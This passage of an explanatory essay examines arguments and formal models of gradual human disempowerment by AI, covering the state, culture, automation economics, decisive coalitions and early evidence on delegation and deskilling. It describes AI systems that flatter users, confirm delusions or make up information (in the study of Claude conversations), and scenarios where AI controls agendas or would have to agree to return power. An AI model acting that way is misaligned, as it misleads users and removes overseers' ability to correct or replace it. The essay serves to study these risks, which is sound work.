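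In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. The same figures can lead to this if AI companies bid against people for land and energy. If the price of land rises thirtyfold over those 50 years, people who are eleven times as rich can afford only about 37% as much land as at the start, though entertainment might be almost free by then. Whether a smaller share leads to real hardship therefore depends on how scarce necessities become and whether the law reserves any of them for people.

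### The state

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight in armies and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to run his police, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd.

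The paper's example of a state that needs its people less is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a state needs little tax from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The comparison supports the argument only up to a point. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one, so institutions can outlast some of the dependence that helped to create them. Unlike oil, however, AI might replace soldiers, judges and clerks.

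Governments would adopt AI because it is efficient and obedient. They would also face a collective action problem, because a country that held back might fall behind its rivals. In the relative version of the outcome, crime falls, services improve and elections continue. Politicians still decide, but they ask AI systems what to propose, how to draft it and what the law means. In the absolute version, the state mainly pursues its own survival and treats human decisions as errors or security risks. Citizens cannot revolt because the government can predict unrest and stop it early.

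### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing for people to carry them. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help their carriers, and others spread because they exploit human weaknesses. Communities that took up very destructive ideas tended to fail, and the ideas disappeared with them. This selection protects people, unlike the selection in the training colleges, which removed what people valued. The protection weakens if AI systems can carry and spread ideas without people.

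They see an early sign of this in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later AI models. Some models from other companies now adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people spread it because it amused them, so it is weak evidence that culture can develop without people. But it does show that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

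AI could also speed up a more familiar process, in which companies test many versions of a video or post and keep the ones that hold attention best. This part of the argument is Goodhart-style, with attention as the measure. The paper's example of relative cultural disempowerment is Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools help their artists make and share more elaborate work than before, but their cultures have little influence in the states they live in. In the absolute version, people can no longer understand or benefit from most of the culture around them, and some of it works against them.

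### When one defence weakens another

People could try to use one system to repair another, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as shifting the burden from one system to the next. If wages disappear, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. If AI content becomes harmful, the state could regulate it, which would give officials more control over what people hear. If voters then demand more direct power over the state, its decisions would depend more on beliefs voters have absorbed from the culture.

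Companies can also use their position in one system to weaken another. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence legislation and public attitudes. An AI company has a similar reason to oppose rules that would reduce its profits, even if no executive wants people to lose influence in general.

The most detailed reply to the paper is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by Tom Davidson, followed by a long exchange with several of the paper's co-authors. Davidson asks why the three systems would not keep one another healthy, since they start out fairly healthy. This is a good question, because the fifth claim is only that the systems affect one another. Prosperous citizens can vote for good laws, and those laws can protect their prosperity. Something else has to start the decline, so the fifth claim adds little unless the third or fourth is true.

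Davidson also suggests a way to avoid shifting the burden. A government could use a tax on AI to give everyone capital once, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Citizens would then not need a new payment from the state every year. They would still need the state to enforce their ownership, as Jan Kulveit pointed out about property in general.

### Everyone, or everyone except a few

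Davidson's main objection is that the argument explains how most people might lose power but not how everybody could. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, cheap copying would push their wages down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Most people own little capital, so he expects extreme inequality, with a small group still in charge.

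That group might include the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies. Davidson finds it hard to see how such people would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. They are few and deal with one another repeatedly, which also made restraint easier for the ten universities. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if people solved alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Critch is far more worried. Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2024 he put the chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result at about 50%. Both figures are personal judgements, and they are not directly comparable because Critch did not assume that anyone had solved alignment.

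Kulveit replied that formal power often stops being real power. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. AI systems in a ministry might likewise serve the ministry, while the minister signs what they produce. Another participant objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew this. The example supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlast the power it once carried, but it is poor evidence that rulers give up real power without resisting.

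One co-author suggested a different route, in which a leader might knowingly accept a deal that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets his AI do as it pleases. Rivals who wanted to keep control for longer would have to match the short-term advantage this gave him. Like Alice and Bob with their two pubs, leaders might also fail to agree on a truce because there is no obviously fair way to divide the gains.

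If Davidson is right, people could still lose control without anyone choosing it. He points out that a small elite might end up with all the power by letting markets take their course, without trying to seize it. But if its members were content with the result, it would be an outcome that some participants want. The same goes for a leader who accepts a hundred good years. The loss of bargaining power is particularly likely to produce an outcome that some participants want, because the people who no longer need others may gain from it, as the island's king does. Only the collective action and Goodhart parts of the argument give the elite a reason to regret the outcome.

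Culture is the most likely way for powerful people to lose control too. Davidson expects people with money to decide what culture gets made, whoever produces it. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want to buy, and that writers with almost no money can influence what the richest people believe. Davidson replies that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. Ownership protects them less than it seems to, because the owner of a clickbait company can profit from its clickbait without believing it and still be misled by another company's.

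### Whether delegation is a loss

The paper mostly treats delegation as a danger. Delegation here means that AI systems make, or in effect settle, decisions that people used to make. Davidson thinks refusing to delegate could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might govern better, much as adults make better decisions than a ten-year-old. On this view, decisions should be judged by whether they are good for people, and people may have more effective control over their lives if somebody more capable carries out their wishes.

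Kulveit replies by asking whose wishes the AI would carry out. If government AI systems served the American state in general, officials would have little to do except approve the systems' output. If they served the president personally, they would turn a republic into something close to a dictatorship. "Aligned" could mean either, so knowing that an AI is aligned isn't enough to tell whether delegating to it is safe for everyone else.

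It also matters whether people can take back the power to decide. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate can still ask for another surgeon. If a government's AI systems decided everything well, and citizens could still replace them, most people would have little to complain about. Kulveit and colleagues fear that citizens would also lose the power to replace the systems, because a state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to accept their decisions. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest for decisions that people can easily reverse, and weakest for control of the police and the army.

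### Whether people could respond as problems appear

A gradual decline, unlike a sudden takeover, leaves time to react. Davidson argues that once it begins, people will understand it much better, have powerful AI to help, and have a very strong reason to act if everyone stands to lose. He would therefore leave most of the work until later. He also shares Shulman's doubt that AI would remain half-aligned, because millions of fast AI systems could work on alignment during the years the decline would take. They would either solve it or turn out to be misaligned enough to cause a more familiar kind of disaster.

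One of the paper's co-authors answered that solving alignment might not be enough. If the safest systems perform much worse than the rest, companies that know how to build them may still sell less safe ones because their competitors do. Another participant noted that today's leaders regularly appoint and listen to bad advisers, so truthful AI would help only those who wanted to hear the truth. Davidson tried to construct the strongest version of this story, in which some twenty leading companies compete, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more to AI. He found it coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, partly because employees at AI companies would have strong reasons to want honest systems.

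Waiting is more reasonable for some parts of the problem than for others. If basic goods became unaffordable, everyone would notice, and nearly everyone would want to act. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice because living standards rise while it happens. In the office with 100 staff hours, an annual reviewer came too late, but she could still move the hours back. Citizens who objected only after their work and taxes no longer mattered might have less power to change anything, because nobody would have to listen to them.

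### Whether any of this is new

Some readers doubt that the argument depends on AI. Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Christiano's first story was about a future catastrophe or described the present, in which institutions already ignore what they cannot measure in the short term. Most people have also lived under governments they could not vote out, and nobody has ever controlled a market or a culture.

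Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They do not claim that existing systems are just or satisfy people completely, and they mention states that seized property, took away rights and committed genocide. But they argue that all those states still relied on people, who therefore kept some influence, and that a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. In their view, the loss of this limit would be new. One participant in the exchange with Davidson added that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large part of their own population.

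History supports this claim only moderately. From 1975, Cambodia's Khmer Rouge government relied on its people to grow rice by hand, but around a fifth of them or more died of execution, hunger or disease. The regime lasted less than four years, as one would expect from the argument, but it fell to an invasion by Vietnam, not to its own people. Its rulers' need for workers did not make them treat people well. At most, that need helped to weaken the government as it destroyed its own workforce, and a government that could grow its rice and guard its borders with machines would not have that weakness.

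## Formal models of disempowerment and what they assume

Critch wrote several versions of his story about automated companies and gave them all the same ending. A mathematical model has to state its assumptions, so anyone can check whether its conclusion follows from them. But those assumptions can also guarantee the conclusion. If the equations only allow human control to fall, it will fall whatever numbers go in. Three models from 2026 differ greatly in how far their assumptions fix the result. One follows officials' ability to overrule AI, another follows firms that replace their workers, and the third counts who can decide what.

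### A government that forgets how to decide

The phrase "the rational outcome of institutional optimization" comes from Sahoo's paper for a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Sahoo imagines a future in which AI matches people's general abilities and helps governments allocate money.

The decline begins with what the paper calls salience capture. AI systems that choose what people see promote whatever holds attention, so visible crises crowd out larger but slower dangers. A government may know that preventing a pandemic would do far more good than responding to one, and still fund the response because the public notices it. This leads to a capacity cascade, in which each crisis takes money and analysts away from prevention. For example, an economist quits because she can never finish her forecasts of slow-building risks. Eventually nobody in the institution can plan far ahead,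 so leaving decisions to AI looks sensible. In the last mechanism, value lock-in, AI systems keep pursuing the values that people gave them in, say, 2026, even after people's values have changed, and by then nobody has the expertise to correct the systems.

The paper turns the capacity cascade into an equation. Let *C* be people's capacity to challenge and change what AI systems recommend, and let *D* be the share of decisions that nobody deliberates about. Then

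*C<sub>t+1</sub> = C<sub>t</sub> × (1 − δD<sub>t</sub> − α)*,

where *δ* is 0.08 and *α* is 0.09. The last term applies only in years when people leave their capacity unused. Under full delegation and disuse, capacity shrinks by 17% a year, which leaves about 3.5% after 18 years. Sahoo argues that below some threshold, institutions would no longer find it worthwhile to rebuild. The paper expects them to reach this threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in anything from 8 to 50 years if the rates of decay are higher or lower.

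Nothing in the equation can raise capacity, so a government that trained new analysts every year would decline as fast as one that trained none. Even a government that delegated only a tenth of its decisions, and used its capacity every year, would lose 0.8% of that capacity annually. Half would be gone after 86 years, and eventually all of it. Any lasting delegation erodes capacity permanently, however much an institution starts with. The equation therefore doesn't support Sahoo's claim that only institutions that start with low capacity lose everything, while those that start with high capacity can keep delegation in check.

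This also explains why the result looks robust. The paper tests slow, medium and fast decay, finds irreversible decline each time, and concludes that the endpoint does not depend on the rates. With this formula, any rates above zero would give the same endpoint. The paper also reports that a full set of protections, including budgets reserved for prevention, puts capacity on a path to recovery. The published equation cannot produce a recovery, so the reported recovery must come from something the paper leaves out. The equations also do not represent values that could lock in, or a separate economy or culture, although the abstract describes simulations of all three.

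The paper reports when capacity reaches the threshold, but not how much capacity the threshold represents. If delegation and disuse are complete from the start, a threshold that institutions reach after 18 years must be 3.5% of the original capacity. At the slowest rates in the paper, capacity would take 65 years to fall that far, whereas the paper reports 40 to 50. These figures might be consistent if delegation grew over time, but the paper does not specify how quickly it grows.

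A model could derive a threshold if it let people rebuild. Suppose capacity starts at 1, and that experts train newcomers, but do so badly when few experts remain. One simple version, with invented numbers, is

*C<sub>t+1</sub> = C<sub>t</sub> × (0.83 + C<sub>t</sub>(1 − C<sub>t</sub>))*.

The threshold then lies at about 22%. An institution at 30% climbs back towards 78%, while one at 20% declines to nothing. With easier training the threshold disappears, so whether it exists depends on how hard it is to rebuild from a small base. MIT describes a model of AI and knowledge that follows this approach more closely. In that model, people who get good answers from AI make less effort to learn, and that effort maintains the knowledge everyone shares. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI can make them worse off, and there can be a tipping point. The decline comes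 from people's choices about learning, whereas Sahoo's equations do not include choices.

The rates of decay also have weak support. The paper cites experiments in which people's ability to correct AI fell by 10% to 15% a month, but treats these as yearly rates. A monthly loss of 10% would compound to 72% a year. For the monthly loss of complex skills, it cites an article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. It also credits a 1989 book with tracking how Britain's prison service lost expertise to private contractors, but Britain's first modern private prison opened in 1992.

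Sahoo cites the American federal budget as evidence for the capacity cascade. Spending on prevention, in 2020 dollars, reportedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% to about 52% of total federal spending. These shares imply total budgets of about $174 billion and $177 billion, but federal outlays were officially about $2.7 trillion in 2007 and $6.8 trillion in 2024, so $150 billion was less than 6% of the 2007 total. The percentages may be shares of only the programmes that Sahoo classified as prevention or crisis response, but the paper does not list those programmes.

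Even if the figures were correct, the case would be little evidence about AI, because AI did not allocate the federal budget in those years. Congress capped much of the budget by law in 2011, which is a simpler explanation for why prevention spending did not recover. Sahoo acknowledges that one country is thin evidence, that the rates are uncertain, that real institutions can change suddenly, and that the model leaves out people who stir up outrage on purpose. The model also lacks a means of recovery, which is a more serious problem than any of these.

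The equation's failure does not refute the verbal argument. Officials who stop making a kind of decision probably do get worse at it, and this could make further delegation the sensible choice. The equation adds only an unsupported timetable to this argument.

### Firms that automate away their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms' decisions about automation and derives their consequences. Several identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. An automated task costs less than a worker, but each further task is harder to hand over. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and some of that money would have gone to these firms. The firms all sell at the same price, so they share the lost sales equally. The model assumes that everyone can foresee this.

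Let *s* be what a firm saves on each automated task, *ℓ* the sales that all the firms together lose when one task is automated, *N* the number of firms, and *k* a number for how quickly automation gets harder. If firm *i* automates a share *a<sub>i</sub>* of its tasks and the average share is *ā*, its profit per task changes by

*sa<sub>i</sub> − ℓā − ½ka<sub>i</sub>²*.

A firm that automates one more task keeps the whole saving but bears only *ℓ*/*N* in lost sales. It therefore automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, whatever the others do. If the firms could choose together, they would stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

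The lost sales per task are

*ℓ = λ(1 − η)w*,

where *w* is the wage, *λ* is the share of their income that workers spend on the product, and *η* is the share of lost income that they recover from new jobs or benefits. In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the product, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their income. With a wage of 100, *s* is 70 and *ℓ* is 35. For ten firms and a *k* of 100, the formulas give the following results per task:

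| | No automation | Best for the firms together | What each firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 66.5% |
| Change in profit | 0 | +6.1 | +1.2 |
| Workers' income | 100 | 75.5 | 53.5 |

Owners and workers would both be better off if the firms stopped at 35%. When the firms go further, owners still earn slightly more than they did before AI, but workers lose nearly half their income. In a harsher version, where automation is equally easy for every task and *ℓ* is larger than *s*, each firm automates everything and profits fall below their original level. This is the same dilemma the ten universities face, with different payoffs.

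A single firm that served the whole market would stop automating at 35%, because it would bear all the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the problem to be worst in industries with many small competitors. If AI also produces more per task than a worker, each firm automates more to try to take customers from the others. These attempts cancel out, but they push automation further beyond what is best for the firms together. Falling wages reduce the incentive to automate, but they remove the problem only if they fall almost to the cost of AI, at which point workers would have little to spend.

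### When the owners have nothing to regret

The owners regret the outcome only under certain conditions. Suppose *k* is 30 in the same example, because the software has become easier to install. Each firm then automates everything, which is also what the firms would choose together. Profits rise by 20 per task and workers' income falls to 30. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that the gap between the firms' separate and joint choices disappears when both reach full automation, but this matters more for the argument about disempowerment than their discussion suggests. If AI cost nothing, each automated task would save the full wage, and the firms could not lose more than that in sales. If it were also effortless to install, the owners together would never do better by holding back. Cheap, easy-to-use AI can therefore impoverish workers while the owners get what they want, although AI that is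 expensive or awkward to use can produce an outcome that neither group wants.

Some people gain even in the first example. The firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so when demand falls, the price falls. Customers whose income does not depend on these firms get the product for less, and workers recover a little of their lost pay through lower prices. Suppliers of AI collect 20 per task when each firm chooses its own level of automation, compared with 10.5 at the level that is best for the firms together. The outcome is worse for all the owners and workers in the model, but the suppliers would presumably prefer it.

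### Whether the lost spending is really lost

The size of the effect depends on the share of their income that workers spend on the products of the automating firms. Half is a high share for one industry. If the share is 2%, *ℓ* falls from 35 to 1.4, and the firms automate only about 1 percentage point more than is best for them collectively. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one industry understates the problem, because people who lose their jobs spend less on everything. This is true, but a claim about the whole economy must also account for what happens to the money that firms save.

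The wages that firms save through automation go partly to owners and partly to AI suppliers and the engineers who install the systems. If all these groups spent the same share of their income on the firms' products as workers do, total sales would not depend on automation and the trap would disappear. In the main version of the model, none of them spends more as automation increases. The paper also examines a version in which owners spend half their profits on the product, as workers do with their wages, and each of the ten firms then automates 63.6% of its tasks instead of 66.5%. This version still treats payments for AI and its installation as money that leaves the market, and at high levels of automation these payments take up most of the savings. The small change therefore does not show that spending by people other than workers hardly matters.

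The trap therefore occurs only if the people who receive the money spend less of it than workers would have. This is plausible, since richer people save more. But the model leaves out investment and interest rates. Savings can pay for new factories or power stations, whose builders also earn and spend, and a central bank can encourage such investment by lowering interest rates.

Re-employment matters just as much. If people who lose their jobs recover 90% of their income, the gap in the example shrinks from 31.5 percentage points to 4.5. If they recover all of it, the gap vanishes, and if they find better-paid work, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research in which displaced workers had large, lasting earnings losses, and they expect recovery to stay incomplete. They also accept that new occupations emerge over time, which a single-period model cannot show.

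Critics have questioned both the economics and the facts. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, an economist's post, treats a similar forecast of collapsing demand, from Citrini Research, as an old mistake that basic economic principles rule out. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites that forecast as part of the public debate but makes the narrower claim that firms in its model may automate too much even if demand does not collapse. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Our AI Fears Have Been Confirmed* accepts the mechanism but doubts that firms are yet replacing workers on a significant scale. Tsoukalas himself has warned, according to NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap*, that the paper describes one economic mechanism and does not predict a crash. According to the paper, falling profits during mass layoffs would be evidence for the mechanism. Ordinary models of competition predict instead that cheaper technology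 raises profits.

### Why a tax on automation works in the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies and find that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the firms' incentives. The tax equals the part of the damage that a firm does not bear itself,

*ℓ(1 − 1/N)*,

which is 31.5 in the example, or nearly a third of the wage. A firm that automates a task then saves 70, pays 31.5 in tax and loses 3.5 in sales. This leaves 35 to set against the growing difficulty of automation, so it stops at 35%.

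A universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount whether or not they have a job, helps the people who receive it. But because it raises sales by a fixed sum, it does not change how much a firm gains from automating one more task. A tax on profits does not change the firm's decision either. If the state takes a quarter of profits, the choice that gave the highest profit before the tax still gives the highest profit after it.

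Giving workers a share of profits changes a firm's incentives, because workers spend some of it on the product. Even if workers received all the profits, firms in the example would still automate 63.6% of their tasks. Retraining also reduces the problem, but removes it only if workers recover their full income.

Agreements between firms fail because each firm gains by breaking them. A coalition of five of the ten firms would automate 52.5% of its tasks if it held together, but each member would do better by automating more. Repeated interaction helped the ten universities keep a truce, but it may help firms less. Firms cannot easily see what share of their rivals' tasks AI performs, and a firm that has dismissed its staff and paid for new systems cannot quickly go back.

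The finding that only a tax works applies to the six remedies compared. A legal limit of 35% on automation would work just as well in the model, which assumes that all firms are identical and that the government knows the right level. In a real industry a tax would have an advantage, because firms that find automation easy could automate more and pay more tax.

Owners might still oppose the tax. If the government kept the revenue, each firm would pay 11 per task, and its profit would be 4.9 lower than before AI, instead of 1.2 higher. If the government returned the revenue to firms as a fixed sum, owners and workers would both be better off than without the tax, but workers who lost their jobs would get none of the revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer the government to spend it on those workers, particularly on retraining. If retraining succeeds, *ℓ* falls, and so does the tax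 the government needs to charge. They also warn that a country that taxes automation when others don't could drive it abroad.

The government also has to decide what to tax. A robot on a factory floor is easy to count, but one AI system may do parts of the work of fifty people. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses the difficulty of measuring the "pay" of an AI worker. A higher tax on company profits would also hit profits that have nothing to do with AI. The government could instead tax companies' use of AI. Taxing only what they pay to use outside models could encourage them to develop their own, though this would be too expensive for most companies that use AI only as a tool. Present tax systems often favour replacing people with software, because the employer then stops paying payroll tax. Ending that advantage would be a modest first step, and it would not require knowing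 the value of *ℓ*.

### Counting who can decide

A society could tax automation perfectly and still let AI make its decisions. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study the power to make decisions using social choice theory, the field of Arrow's theorem. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a question whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if removing any one member would end this power.

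In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are ten such groups. The report proposes to track which coalitions are decisive, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Changes to the committee affect these measures in different ways:

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
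| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows what Moon and Boudreaux call disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in a decision. The last two rows show AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the groups that decide. Once the third AI system joins, people can no longer decide anything without an AI system's support, and the AI systems can decide everything without people.

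AI can also gain power by controlling the agenda. Suppose five people still vote, but an AI system picks which two of twenty proposals they consider. The voters look as powerful as before, but they cannot choose any of the other eighteen. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle route because people would not know about the options they never saw. Counting votes would miss this loss, so anyone measuring power also has to examine how the options are selected.

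Voting rights can also mislead when members do not vote independently. In the committee of three people and two AI systems, every minimal coalition includes a person. But if both systems run the same model and always vote the same way, they need only one person's support to win. A person who wants to defeat them has to persuade both of the others.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive on every question. If that coalition consisted of one AI system, people would have lost all control. But the same description fits a human dictatorship, and also a society in which every citizen has a veto, because the only decisive coalition is then everyone. Identifying disempowerment therefore requires knowing who is in the coalitions as well as how many there are, which is presumably why the report tracks both.

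Describing the end state also does not explain why people could never leave it. Constitutions can change, and dictators have lost power. Boudreaux gives three reasons in the interview: AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might lack the skills to use it, and it would be expensive to remove AI from so many institutions. All three are plausible, but they need separate evidence because a list of decisive coalitions contains no information about motives, skills or costs.

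Moon and Boudreaux recommend that developers and governments test how AI systems affect human decision-making, as they already test for other dangers. They say governments should consider requiring a minimum number of people in every decisive coalition for elections, armed forces and critical infrastructure. Institutions should track who belongs to these coalitions over many years, because each change alone may not look alarming. They should also check whether they could still restore human decision-making. RAND reports that its researchers are developing "agency audits" for this purpose. Boudreaux also suggests monitoring how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of task each AI system handles.

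When officials override a smaller share of a system's recommendations, they may have stopped checking, or the system may have improved. An auditor could tell the difference by inserting recommendations with known errors and seeing how many the officials catch. An institution required to keep a minimum number of people can also meet that requirement with people who approve everything. Sahoo raises a similar worry about public registers where citizens can challenge AI decisions. If officials record every challenge but almost none succeeds, the register may lead people to accept even more delegation.

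### What can be borrowed from one model for another

The three models support different parts of the claim that disempowerment could be a locally rational outcome nobody wants:

| | Choices are locally rational | Outcome is unanimously worse | Outcome is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo | Assumes it; nobody in the equations chooses | Does not examine it | Builds it into the equation |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Derives it | Derives it for owners and workers, under some conditions | Does not model it |
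| Moon and Boudreaux | Does not derive it | Does not examine it | Defines an end state but needs further reasons why it would last |

The rational choices in *The AI Layoff Trap* cannot simply be combined with the irreversibility in one of the other models, because the owners in the layoff model lose income, not authority. They regret the result, but they can still vote, lobby for a tax and, at some cost, hire people again. People in the end state that Boudreaux fears could do nothing about it, but the model of coalitions does not show that sensible choices would take them there.

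A model that joined the two would have to show that the choices leading to an outcome people regret also destroy their means of changing it. The automation tax suggests how this might happen, because it needs inspectors who can work out how many tasks a firm has automated. A tax authority might replace its inspectors with AI for the same reasons as any other employer, and by the time firms wanted the tax, it might have nobody on its staff who could check the figures. Changing the outcome would then depend heavily on whether the authority could train new inspectors quickly enough. None of the three models includes both the decision to replace inspectors and the training of new ones.

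## What has been observed so far

If people are losing control of their institutions as the argument describes, some signs should appear long before the end state. Institutions would delegate more decisions, and their staff would get worse at making them. The people affected would find decisions harder to contest, attempts to reverse the delegation would fail, and participants who disliked the result would carry on anyway. Nobody has followed one institution through this whole sequence. The evidence comes from hospitals, offices, benefit agencies and AI companies, and most of it covers only one step at a time.

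### How much firms and governments delegate

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at Stanford, starts instead from a US Census survey that puts the share of firms at about 20%. The Census counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, and large firms adopt AI more often, so the two figures are less contradictory than they look.

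Neither figure measures delegation, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter still decides what the letter says. According to the same index, the use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, was in single digits in almost every business function. The National also cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, in which generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours by August 2025.

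Some delegation happens without the employer's knowledge. *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a study in which workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had an official subscription. The first figure includes companies where only some workers do this, and there might be very few such workers at each company. But it shows that a company can start relying on AI without any manager deciding that it should.

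Armstrong and Shah's group at MIT studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing (*Humans in the Loop*, 2026). Where companies had introduced generative AI, professional and technical staff did less of the work themselves and spent more time supervising it. Some customer service workers, for example, now monitor customers' conversations with a bot. This is the change we would expect if the argument is right, but supervisors still make the decisions if they regularly correct the bot instead of approving everything.

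Armstrong and Shah also found that companies used the same kind of tool in very different ways. They conclude that employers have a lot of discretion, which is evidence against the idea that competition already determines how much firms delegate. This evidence is early, however, because most of these companies had been experimenting for about three years, and selection can take many years, as it did among the training colleges.

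Figures for governments are older and cruder. The US Government Accountability Office counted 571 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. A system that sorts emails and one that helps to decide who gets a visa each count as one use, so the totals show rapid adoption but not how many decisions officials have handed over to AI.

The companies that make AI have probably delegated the most. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its systems. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, examine its internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR also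 concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

### Whether people lose skills they stop using

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it.

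If lost skill explains the whole drop, these doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would earlier have found one. It is doubtful that lost skill explains all of it, because even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is also below the old rate. Such software usually raises detection, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients. The doctors were also busier, performing 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could not randomly assign some doctors to go without AI. They also did not test whether the skill came back with practice, so the study does not show whether delegation is hard to reverse.

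Randomised experiments provide more conclusive evidence about learning a new skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some Turkish secondary school pupils a chatbot for practising mathematics. These pupils solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without one, but did 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with access to AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. Participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

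These experiments lasted hours or weeks and tested individuals. An institution can lose a skill without anyone in it getting worse if its experts retire and their successors never learned it. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills companies needed. Some tools let novices do a job that had previously taken an expert, while others required more expertise from the person checking the output.

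Supervision can also fail while supervisors still have the necessary skill. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people stop paying attention when they must repeatedly approve an agent's actions. Mitchell told CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, that people who no longer practise a skill come to rely on the system to repair itself. Pilots and plant operators have known about this problem for decades, so their industries require regular practice, but few offices do.

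### What people hand over in private conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured a more personal kind of disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered if her beliefs become inaccurate, or if her value judgements or actions stop reflecting her own values. AI models rated the potential for each of these three changes in the conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

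Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. That would still be 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million. There were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that the user had acted in a way that did not reflect their values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice do not always come back to tell the chatbot.

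Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software. The ratings are somewhat uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one.

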